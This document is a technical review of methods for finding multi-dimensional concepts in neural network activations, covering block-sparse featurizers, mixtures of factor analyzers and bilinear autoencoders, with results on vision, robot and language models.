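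With δ set to match an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian featurizer gave its shortest descriptions at block sizes of 2 to 4, and the best size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. In every curve, descriptions were shorter at these sizes than at b = 1, the SAE case. The vanilla featurizer did best at sizes of 1 to 3. The group-lasso featurizer could use the largest blocks but left a larger residual. Fel and colleagues tried few block sizes and found shallow minima, so they trust only the direction of the effect.

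The improvement over b = 1 in these curves must come mainly from the smaller residual. The saving in the worked example does not explain it, because each curve keeps G and k fixed while b changes, so identifying the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every point. Larger blocks reduce the residual by using more directions and more active coefficients, but the description length counts both, so the result still favours blocks. The result is less clear for the vanilla featurizer, the closest of the three to an ordinary SAE, because single directions (b = 1) sometimes gave the shortest description.

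### How many dimensions a block uses

A block of 16 directions need not use all of them equally. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank. If λ₁ to λ_b are the variances of a block's coefficients along their principal components, and λ₁ is the largest, then

stable rank = (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_b²)/λ₁²

A block's measured dimension is 1 if the block uses a single direction and b, the number of directions in the block, if it varies equally in all of them. In DINOv3, the average levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 directions. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues say that this average covers 32,000 concepts and that a block rarely exceeds 4. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, and find this unsurprising because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

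The stable rank is closer to a span dimension than to an intrinsic one, since an evenly covered circle has a stable rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. It also gives little weight to minor directions. A block with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.25 in 15 others has a stable rank of only 1.9. Its effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread, is 14.2. Fel and colleagues also computed the effective rank, which was roughly 10 out of a possible 16 for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers. It is therefore safer to say that a typical block has about three dominant dimensions than that a typical concept is three-dimensional.

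The average stable rank also depends on how well blocks correspond to concepts. A block that merges three unrelated line segments can have a stable rank of 3 without containing any multi-dimensional concept, and splitting a manifold between two blocks lowers the stable rank of both.

### Recognising classes and mapping images

Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks correspond to recognisable concepts by looking for the single block that best detected each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Blocks scored higher than single atoms at every number of active blocks, and larger blocks did better. But part of this advantage comes from the test, because the team used the labels to fit the best direction inside a block for each class,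 while an atom has only one direction.

They also mapped where each concept is active in an image. With 64 active blocks, the maps for blocks of four directions were about five times smoother from patch to patch than those for single atoms. One would expect this if a block holds a whole manifold, because as a point moves around a circle, for example, its norm stays constant while each coordinate rises and falls. But the norm of several unrelated coefficients would also tend to fluctuate less than any one of them, so smoothness alone does not show that a block holds one concept.

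Looking inside individual blocks gives better evidence. Fel and colleagues chose points along a path in a block that responds to cabbages and cauliflowers, then generated an image to match each point. The images changed gradually from leaves to florets. Another block represents the parts of an arch in order from base to top, in viaducts as well as churches.

Linear probes trained on the featurizers' codes classified images better than probes trained on the raw activations. For segmentation and depth estimation, the probes on codes came close to the probes on raw activations but did not beat them.

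### The curve manifold in InceptionV1

In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1's early layers that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Together, their preferred orientations span the full 360 degrees, with some gaps. In 2024, Gorton found SAE atoms that fill most of these gaps. Fel and colleagues argue that both the neurons and the atoms are fragments of one manifold.

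They trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 directions and showed the network drawings of curves at every orientation θ. One block stayed active throughout, and its contribution m(θ) traced a closed loop. Such a loop can be written as a Fourier series:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …

where p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors. The term for a given ω, called a harmonic or mode, goes round its own loop ω times as the curve turns once. An ordinary circle has only the first. The block had several, as the table shows.

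| Share of variance (%) | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null baseline: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In 2020, Olah and colleagues noticed that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Fel and colleagues propose that this happens because these neurons read the second harmonic, which is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees.

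Any response to orientation has a Fourier series, so noise could also produce higher harmonics. To rule this out, the team kept only the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal total variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics were about 470 and 314 times stronger in the real data than in this baseline. The block did not create these harmonics either, because a linear map cannot add harmonics. The block was active at every orientation, so its output was a linear function of its input.

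Random noise is an easy baseline to beat, though. Even a smooth response that rises and falls once per turn has higher harmonics unless it is an exact sine wave. The test shows that the manifold is more than a plain circle, but not that the network treats each harmonic as a separate feature. The higher harmonics may just allow sharper readouts. A linear probe that uses only the first harmonic falls to half its peak 60 degrees from its preferred orientation, while one that adds the first three in equal amounts reaches half its peak at about 28.5 degrees.

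The curve manifold also shows how much stable rank can understate the number of dimensions a manifold occupies. Its intrinsic dimension is one, but its first four harmonics account for 96% of the variance and can occupy eight dimensions. If these harmonics trace circles in perpendicular planes, the stable rank is only about 2.3, and a block of three directions could capture at most 68% of the manifold's variance.

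### Lighting and shadow

Fel and colleagues looked for concepts that describe a scene rather than the objects in it. They rendered 12 three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, and moved a simulated sun around and above each one. They then ranked the blocks of a DINOv3 featurizer by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all the images.

One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the shadow the object cast. Both fired for every model. As the sun circled an object, the norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every solar elevation from 15 to 90 degrees. Position within the block ordered patches by how brightly they were lit.

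The team controlled the lighting, so they could check this block's label against a known physical quantity, which is rarely possible for featurizers. The match held across 12 shapes, so the block is unlikely to be responding to one particular object. But the team selected the blocks on the same series of renders, so some agreement was guaranteed. The result is also weaker evidence for multi-dimensional blocks than the curve manifold is, because the norm is a single number and a single SAE atom might follow the brightness as well. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to break the lighting into many directions, but they do not report testing one on these scenes.

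### Concepts spread over several blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained their own block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Using simple generated images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency or shape, they found blocks dedicated to each property. Removing and inserting blocks on ImageNet photographs affected the concepts the blocks seemed to represent. But most features were split among several blocks, so Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect, and they don't report how many. The splitting they found in synthetic data evidently also occurs in real models, and the single block for all curves may be unusually tidy.

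They also extended the method to a crosscoder, which learns one code for the activations of two models and decodes it separately for each. Some of a block's dimensions can represent a concept found only in DINOv3 while others represent an unrelated concept found only in CLIP. Blocks introduce this problem, because in an ordinary crosscoder a single coefficient would have to represent both concepts. To address it, they reserved 2,048 blocks for each model and shared another 4,096. The crosscoder then recovered 82% of the blocks from a featurizer trained on DINOv3 alone, but only 53% of those from one trained on CLIP. CLIP's visual concepts may largely be a subset of DINOv3's, or they may be harder to recover.

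### Robots

Models that control robots combine images, written instructions and readings from the robot's joints. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* trained vanilla featurizers and matching SAEs on about 52 million activations from such models. One block responded both to pictures of containers and to words for them, with different words in different regions. Another tracked the position of the robot's hand in space, although the joint readings give the model only angles.

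Blocks of 16 directions had an average stable rank of about 5.3 in one of these models, MolmoAct2, and about 3 in DINOv3. The typical dimension therefore varies even among networks that process images.

A single block also predicted the robot's state and its progress through a task better than a single SAE atom, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more than removing an atom. This is partly because each block had three directions, while each atom had one. The SAEs were better on some other measures. When the researchers edited image activations to redirect the robot to a different object, a chosen set of SAE atoms reproduced 97% of the intended effect in new scenes, while a smaller set of blocks reproduced 85%.

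### The doubt about language and video

Fel and colleagues' doubt about applying block sparsity to language extends to video. Their concern is that words and video frames come in sequence, so what is present at one moment depends on what came before. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, explain why this is a problem for SAEs. An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to the next. Interpreted as a probability model, it assumes that

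P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) P(z₂) … P(z_T)

where z_t is the code for token t. The concepts at one token then carry no information about those at the next, and the number of active concepts has the same distribution at the beginning of a text as at the end.

Neither assumption held in the two language models tested. The intrinsic dimension of the activations rose steadily with a token's position in the text, which suggests that later tokens carry more concepts. The 500 preceding activations could also explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. This is much more than the 22% or so that 500 random directions would explain in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

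The same criticism applies to block-sparse featurizers, which also process each token separately. The vanilla and Grassmannian versions keep a fixed number of blocks active, which may be too few for later tokens, but the group-lasso version can adjust the number.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. On Gemma 2 2B, it explained about as much variance as ordinary SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events, while the SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word.

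*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) made a smaller change to the SAE, setting aside 20% of its atoms for slowly changing content and adding a loss that makes these atoms' coefficients similar on neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts. In Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, probes on the resulting codes identified a passage's topic much better than probes on standard SAE codes, and identified parts of speech equally well or slightly worse.

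These results show that a featurizer benefits from modelling sequence, but neither team tested blocks or video. Neighbouring patches in an image are also dependent, since they often show the same object, yet block-sparse featurizers still found useful structure in images. The two approaches are also compatible, since the contrastive loss from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* could be added to a block-sparse featurizer.

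There are few direct tests on language models. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware SAE found calendar blocks in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without modelling sequence. In *bsf_070926*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asher577 describes a vanilla featurizer for layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B. It has 4,096 blocks of 64 directions each, with 16 blocks active per token. It explained 86.5% of the variance, but only 362 blocks ever fired, and about eight of them were almost always active and carried roughly half of the code's energy.

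A follow-up model, *bsf_071226*, adjusts the selection to favour rarely selected blocks, which kept 1,927 of 2,048 in use, though about 1,700 of those fired on only about one token in 10,000. The model explained 84.8% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for an SAE, but it used 1,024 active coefficients per token and the SAE used 80. An automatic test of the blocks' descriptions gave an average score of 0.81 per block. Weighting blocks by how often they fire lowered the average to 0.67, because the rare blocks were easier to describe than the ones that fire often.

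## Dividing activation space into local regions

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) assumes that activations fall into many regions, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation, whereas a block-sparse featurizer learns subspaces that apply throughout activation space. Statisticians have used such mixtures since the 1990s, and *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied them to language models. The paper builds on evidence that activations cluster by meaning and vary in only a few dimensions within each cluster, although they span many dimensions overall.

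### Factor analysis and the mixture

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measured numbers by a few hidden ones, called factors. For an activation with R factors, the model is

x = μ + Wz + ε

where μ is the mean activation and z lists the R factors, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each column of W, called a loading, is the direction in which one factor moves the activation. The noise ε is independent in every dimension, and a diagonal matrix Ψ holds its variances. The activations then follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance

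C = WWᵀ + Ψ

This describes a cloud of points around μ that is wide along the loadings and thin in other directions. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a full covariance matrix would contain about 8.4 million separate numbers, while ten loadings contain 40,960. As with the directions inside a block, rotating the loadings leaves C unchanged, so the data determine the subspace the loadings span but not the individual axes.

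A mixture combines K such clouds. Region k has its own centroid μ_k and loadings W_k, and all regions share Ψ. The model assumes that each activation arises by choosing one region, with probability p_k, and then drawing a point from its cloud. The density of activations is therefore

p(x) = Σ p_k N(x; μ_k, C_k), summed over the K regions

where N(x; μ_k, C_k) is the Gaussian density of region k at x.

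### Fitting the regions and splitting an activation

Shafran and colleagues fit the mixture in three steps:

1. Run K-means on a sample of activations. This algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest of K centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its activations, and repeats. The results are the starting values of μ_k.
2. Set every p_k to 1/K, fill the loadings with random numbers, and set every noise variance to 1.
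3. Adjust all of these values together by gradient descent to minimise the average of −log p(x).

The loss in step 3 decreases as the model places higher density where activations occur. Unlike an SAE's loss, it has no reconstruction error or sparsity penalty. Training can settle in a poor solution, depending on the starting centroids. Shafran and colleagues found that training converged slightly faster from randomly chosen activations than from K-means centroids, but reached a worse likelihood. With completely random centroids, training took about 39,000 steps, compared with 28,000 after K-means, and the centroids ended up closer together.

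After training, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation came from each region, called the region's responsibility:

r_k(x) = p_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ p_j N(x; μ_j, C_j), summed over all regions j

The responsibilities add up to 1. They depend on the shape of each region as well as the distance to its centroid. For example, if a region has a single loading of length 3 and a noise variance of 1, its variance is 10 along the loading and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Its density 3 units from the centroid along the loading is then about 57 times its density 3 units away in a perpendicular direction.

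The position inside a region comes from the average value of the factors given the activation:

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

This formula gives less weight to noisy dimensions and shrinks the coordinates slightly towards zero. In the same example, the point 3 units along the loading gets a coordinate of 0.9 instead of 1. The full reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ r_k(x)(μ_k + W_kẑ_k)

If one region has nearly all the responsibility, only two terms matter: the centroid μ_k, which gives the region, and the local offset W_kẑ_k, which gives the position within it.

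### Covering a curve with flat regions

Each region is flat, but several neighbouring regions can follow a curve. Take a circle of radius one and N regions with one loading each. Each region covers an arc, with its centroid just inside the arc's midpoint and its loading along the tangent. If the centroids are placed as well as possible, the largest distance between a flat piece and its arc is

(1 − cos(π/N))/2

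The error is below 5% of the radius with 7 regions and below 1% with 16. An SAE that uses one atom per point needs 63 atoms to get below 5% and 315 to get below 1%, because an atom can only scale a direction from the origin, while a region's loading runs along the curve.

A single region with two loadings could also cover the whole circle, with its centroid at the centre. But its Gaussian would have its highest density in the empty middle of the ring, so a mixture with enough regions can usually reach a higher likelihood by dividing the circle among several of them.

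The fit does not show which regions belong to the same curve, so Shafran and colleagues link each centroid to its nearest neighbours and explore outwards from a chosen region. An MFA therefore recovers local pieces of a manifold directly, but when a concept spans several regions, those regions still have to be regrouped, as SAE atoms do.

### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 6 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B. For each layer, they trained three mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, and each region had ten loadings. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations and ran K-means on a sample of 4 million.

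A region is narrow if its most typical examples share a specific token or phrase, and broad if they cover a wider theme. One narrow region in Llama contains uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centroid makes words such as "Association", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely. The region's loadings separate different uses of the word: one corresponds to "League" and "Football", another to "Commission" and "Congress". A broad region covers genres of fiction, with loadings for fantasy, television series and spy stories.

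An automatic labeller classified 50 regions from each mixture as broad or narrow. Using more regions increased the proportion of narrow ones. Most of Llama's regions remained broad even with 32,000 regions, while Gemma's tended to be organised around particular tokens. The region labels are reliable because three people and the labeller agreed completely on a sample of 29. The team also classified loadings by whether they tracked meaning or form, and those that tracked form were more common in narrow regions. That result is less certain because people agreed only modestly on the labels (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The individual loadings are also determined only up to a rotation, so another training run could produce different ones for the same subspace.

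Concepts often spanned several regions. In one neighbourhood, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered emotions. Neighbouring regions tended to have related meanings, but a shared theme is weaker evidence of a manifold than a recovered curve. The regions for happiness and surprise could be pieces of one continuous surface or separate clusters that happen to be close. Telling which would require a concept with known values, such as dates or hues.

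### Interpretability compared with SAEs

To compare the mixtures with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method and judged whether each part made sense in its context. The interpretable fraction is the total length of the parts that did, divided by the total length of all parts:

Σ‖v_i‖ over interpretable parts / Σ‖v_i‖ over all parts

The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for SAEs.

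But the two scores come from different procedures. For an SAE, a language model checked whether each active atom's published description fit the token and its context. For a mixture, people compared the activation with the ten nearest and ten farthest points in the same region. They counted the local offset as interpretable if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was absent or much weaker among the distant points. An SAE atom can therefore fail because its description is poor, whereas the test for local offsets doesn't use descriptions.

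The weighting by length also favours the mixture, which has only two parts. If the centroid is nine times as long as the offset, an interpretable centroid alone gives a score of 0.9. The centroid also includes whatever all activations in the layer share, and this counts as interpretable along with the rest. The mixture gives a much shorter explanation of each activation, but the difference between 0.96 and 0.29 probably exaggerates how much clearer that explanation is.

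### Locating the information a model uses

Labeling a region does not show whether the model uses it, so Shafran and colleagues ran two tests from MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate information in a model. In each, the experimenter replaces part of one prompt's activation with the corresponding part from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should. RAVEL uses facts about cities. Replacing the part that represents the continent, for example, should change the model's answer about the continent and leave its other answers unchanged. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions, and the part to be located represents the position of the correct option.

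The table gives accuracy in percent. DBM (desiderata-based masking) uses labelled examples to select which coordinates to replace. The PCA, SAE and MFA columns give results when DBM selects among the features each method found, and the DBM column gives results when it selects among the activation's own coordinates. DAS (distributed alignment search) uses the labels to learn the subspace itself.

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
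|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
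| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks and DBM on five. DAS beat the mixture on six, including by more than 20 points on MCQA in Llama, where PCA also beat the mixture.

Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures for this comparison on the benchmark's own training data, rather than using the large ones described above. They used 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported results for the best combination of settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so part of the mixtures' lead over them may come from fitting the task.

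Two further experiments tested how much the regions contributed. On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer with the same number of loadings scored as well as the mixture, so dividing the space into regions gave no advantage. In Gemma, using only the centroids worked about as well. On MCQA, the single factor analyzer reached only about 35% in both models. Centroids alone reached 39% in Gemma, compared with 80% for the full mixture. MCQA is therefore better evidence than RAVEL that regions and local offsets are useful together, although DAS also had its largest lead on MCQA.

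### Steering towards a centroid

Because a centroid is a location in activation space, Shafran and colleagues steer by moving the activation part of the way towards it:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

where α is between 0 and 1. They compared 250 randomly chosen centroids per mixture with 250 SAE atoms, which they added to the activation in the usual way. A further baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts about a concept and adds the result.

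Each model continued the prompt "I think that" eight times at each of 15 strengths. A language model then gave the continuations two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well they expressed the intended concept and one for fluency. The final score for each centroid or atom was the harmonic mean of these two scores at its best strength. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

On Gemma, centroids had roughly twice the median score of either SAE atoms or difference in means. On Llama, their median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve scores. The results also depended on the intervention method. In a separate trial on Gemma's layer 18, centroids averaged 0.24 with partial movement and 0.12 when added as vectors, while SAE atoms averaged 0.18 with partial movement and 0.20 when added. All of these averages are low on a scale that goes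 up to 2.

The gain came from expressing the concept better, since centroids usually reduced fluency slightly. On Gemma, centroids had fluency scores between 0.84 and 0.90, while SAE atoms scored 0.97 and 1.00 at the two layers, possibly because moving towards a centroid also shrinks everything else in the activation. The comparison also depends on the concept descriptions. Those for SAE atoms came from a public database, while Shafran and colleagues used a language model to write the centroids' descriptions. An inaccurate description could lower an atom's score even if the atom has a clear effect.

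Two other baselines, prompting and ReFT-r1, performed better overall. Prompting asks the model to include the concept, while ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. On Gemma, centroids matched both in expressing the concept, but the text was less fluent. A prompt is therefore simpler and works better for a concept that someone can already name. Centroids are more useful for finding concepts to steer towards when nobody has specified them.

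### One region or a sum of concepts

The main objection to the method is that it does not model superposition. A mixture assumes that each activation comes from one region, but in the additive model an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. Fel and colleagues describe an MFA as a block model with exactly one active block. Its responsibilities can be spread over several regions, but this expresses uncertainty about which region produced the activation, not the presence of several at once.

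Two unit circles in perpendicular planes make the problem concrete. Let x = p + q, with p on the first circle and q on the second, so ‖x‖² = 2. Suppose that one region has learned the plane of the first circle and another the plane of the second, and that they reconstruct p and q exactly. Both explain x equally well, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, and the mixture returns

x̂ = ½p + ½q

The error is also ½p + ½q, and its squared length is 1/2, so a quarter of the squared norm remains unexplained even though both parts were exactly right. The weights must add up to 1, so no other choice does better. For example, giving all the weight to one region leaves half unexplained. With n concepts of equal size, the unexplained share is (1 − 1/n)². For four concepts this is 56%, which would give an R² of 0.44, close to the roughly 0.47 at which an MFA's overall reconstruction levelled off in Fel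 and colleagues' synthetic test with four active concepts.

The mixture can avoid this error by giving each combination of circles its own region. A region with four loadings can span both planes and reconstruct x exactly. But with 50 circles, there are 1,225 possible combinations if two are active at a time and 230,300 if four are. A block-sparse featurizer needs only 50 blocks in either case. Dividing the circles into arcs requires even more regions, because two circles with seven arcs each have 49 combinations of arcs.

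Such regions would also be hard to interpret as pieces of a single concept. Bhalla and colleagues prove this for methods that represent activations by landmark points. Suppose that two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and every point on the second is at least δ from the origin. If all landmarks lie within ε of the sum of the manifolds, each is at least δ − ε from the first manifold. For the two unit circles, landmarks within 0.05 of the data are at least 0.95 from either circle. Each landmark represents a combination of positions on the two manifolds, so moving to the next one may change either concept or both. The result applies to an MFA when its regions are small, but a large region's centroid can lie far from the data, as it does when one region holds a whole circle.

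### Adding the regions' subspaces

In their synthetic test, Fel and colleagues tried a repair that ignores the responsibilities and uses least squares to add the best-fitting subspaces. For the two circles, this selects both planes and returns p + q exactly. The repair greatly improved the results in that test, which shows that the mixture had learned useful subspaces even though it could not add them. Fel and colleagues stress that the repair is only a heuristic, because training still assumes one region per activation. A consistent version would need a probability model in which several factors can be active together, which they leave to future work. The repair also does not use the centroids, so the steering results do not apply to it.

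### How much the objection matters in practice

The objection from the two circles is weaker for real activations, because concepts do not combine freely. A text about football is likely to mention leagues and teams but not catheters, so a mixture can cover many common combinations with one region each. Each region also adds its ten loadings together, so up to ten directions can vary at once within it. The objection is strongest for concepts that combine with many others.

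Reconstruction error partly indicates how well this works. Shafran and colleagues measured it as the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The K-means column shows the error when each activation is approximated by its nearest centroid, with no local offset.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 1,000 centroids | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
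| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs always had the lower error, but their figures show exceptions at two layers. One is Llama's layer 8, where even 1,000 bare centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error. This suggests a problem with that SAE or its inputs, so the result is weak evidence about mixtures. At the other three layers, the largest mixture's error ranged from 3% below the SAE's to 35% above it, which is a good result for a method that describes most activations by one region and ten coordinates.

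MFAs did less well when Bhalla and colleagues trained one on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. It explained only about 55% of the variance, while most of their SAEs explained 84% to 89%. The two studies used different SAEs, and perhaps mixtures of different sizes, so it is unclear how large the gap usually is. Another weakness of an MFA is that it assigns every activation to some region, even when the activation is far from anything in the training data and no region fits it well.

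Even a low reconstruction error would not fully answer the objection, because a mixture cannot reuse what it learns about a concept across regions. Years, for example, appear in texts about football, films and medicine. If the regions divide activations by topic, the mixture has to learn the curve for years separately in each one, and nothing in the fit connects the copies. A block can represent the same curve in every topic, and Dalili and Mahdavi's calendar blocks suggest that language models do have such subspaces. The RAVEL result also fits this view, since a single factor analyzer, with one subspace for all the activations, worked as well as many local subspaces.

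The objection therefore matters most for using an MFA to isolate the manifold of one concept. It matters less for mapping topics or choosing steering targets, which only require a region to correspond to a recognisable kind of text, even if the region combines several concepts.

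## Autoencoders with nonlinear latents and methods that partition the space

Block-sparse featurizers and mixtures of factor analyzers cover a curved manifold with flat pieces. The latents (the numbers in an autoencoder's code) of a bilinear autoencoder are instead quadratic, so they can respond to a curved shape as a whole. VAEase, a modified variational autoencoder, adjusts how many latents it uses for each activation. Like both autoencoders, neighbour distance minimization works without labels. It divides the dimensions of activation space into perpendicular subspaces, each meant to hold one kind of information.

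### Detecting a circle with one quadratic latent

Points on a circle of radius r in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors v and v′ have the form x = r cos θ v + r sin θ v′. A linear latent computes w·x + c. As θ goes round the circle, this value varies equally far above and below c, its value at the centre. It is positive at every angle only if c is positive, but then the latent also fires at the centre, where the concept is absent. So no single linear latent can separate the whole circle from its centre.

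A quadratic latent can measure the squared distance from the origin in the plane:

q(x) = (v·x)² + (v′·x)² = r² cos² θ + r² sin² θ = r²

It returns r² at every angle and 0 at the centre. Adding a vector perpendicular to the plane leaves the output unchanged, so concepts in perpendicular subspaces do not interfere.

The same latent can be written as q(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = vvᵀ + v′v′ᵀ. The eigenvectors of Q with nonzero eigenvalues span the plane of the circle, so anyone who has the weights can find the plane without running any inputs. A weighted sum of quadratic latents is also quadratic, and its matrix is the same weighted sum of their matrices. A group of SAE atoms can't be summarized by a single matrix in this way, because the ReLU makes the group's joint behaviour depend on which atoms are active.

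The latent q detects the circle but does not locate a point on it. Other quadratic latents give the angle only up to half a turn, because x and −x have the same squares and products. One has to project the activation onto the plane to find the point's position.

### Training a bilinear autoencoder

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use latents that each multiply two linear readings:

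f_j(x) = (a_j·x)(b_j·x)

One such product cannot detect the whole circle, because it is zero wherever either linear reading is zero, and every linear reading is zero on at least one pair of opposite points. A sum of two such products can, since it equals q when a₁ = b₁ = v and a₂ = b₂ = v′. Dooms and Gauderis call such sums composite latents.

The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of coordinates of x, rather than x itself. If X lists these products and B is the matrix that turns them into latents, then f = BX and the reconstruction is X̂ = BᵀBX. An activation with 1,024 coordinates has more than a million products, but the error simplifies to

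‖X̂ − X‖² = fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴, where K_ij = (a_i·a_j)(b_i·b_j)

and training needs only the latents and the dot products in K.

A penalty also encourages each latent to be active on few tokens. For a latent's values f over n tokens, it is

(‖f‖₁/‖f‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖f‖₂ the usual length. The penalty is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 1 if it responds equally strongly to all of them. Halving every value leaves it unchanged, so it does not push latents towards zero as an ordinary sparsity penalty does. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, it lowered this measure from 0.6 to 0.2 with no loss of accuracy.

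### Finding composite latents from the weights

To learn which latents belong together, Dooms and Gauderis add a bottleneck. A matrix D compresses 16,384 latents into 2,048 mixtures, so the reconstruction becomes

X̂ = BᵀDᵀDBX

A good reconstruction through so few mixtures has to exploit relations between latents, and the entries of DᵀD record them. The search for manifolds then has four steps:

1. Raise the entries of DᵀD to the fourth power, which makes small ones negligible, and look for rows with several large entries of similar size.
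2. Take the ten latents with the largest entries in such a row, and combine them into a weighted sum.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the sum's matrix, and keep the three most important directions.
4. Project activations onto these directions and plot them.

Only the last step uses data. The projection is linear, so it cannot bend a straight arrangement into a curve. But the plots show only the 64,000 of 256,000 activations to which the composite responds most strongly. Dooms and Gauderis warn that leaving out weak responses can create a gap that is not in the data, so an empty middle is not enough to establish a ring.

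One composite from layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B arranged the first digits of years in a circle centred away from the origin, and another arranged different senses of "new" in a triangle. Subordinating conjunctions and negated verbs looked like ordinary linear directions. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates, judged that roughly half had some nonlinear structure, and published the most interesting. Some of the other subspaces look like accidents of superposition. One has words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other, and the two groups are probably unrelated.

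These are promising candidates, but the evidence is mostly visual. Dooms and Gauderis did not measure how well position on the circle predicts the digits, and they left causal tests and steering to future work.

Autoencoders trained from different random seeds had over 99% similarity in BᵀB, the complete map from products to reconstructions. Individual latents agreed less well, with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 when the team matched them between runs with different sparsity penalties. However, even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8, because its latents overlap. The manifolds come from composites, and the team does not report whether the same composites recur across runs.

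The comparison with SAEs is also hard to interpret because the bilinear autoencoders have no limit on the number of active latents. At most layers, they reconstructed the products better than a TopK SAE with 50 active atoms. When Dooms and Gauderis limited the number of active latents in a related design, it needed more than 500 to reach a competitive error.

### A variational autoencoder with a varying number of latents

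Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, start from the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder gives each latent a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and passes the decoder a random draw z_j from that distribution. For an activation with d dimensions, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖²/(2γ) + (d/2) log γ + ½ Σ (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1)

The number γ is the variance allowed for reconstruction errors, and training fits it along with the model's other parameters, so there is no sparsity setting to choose.

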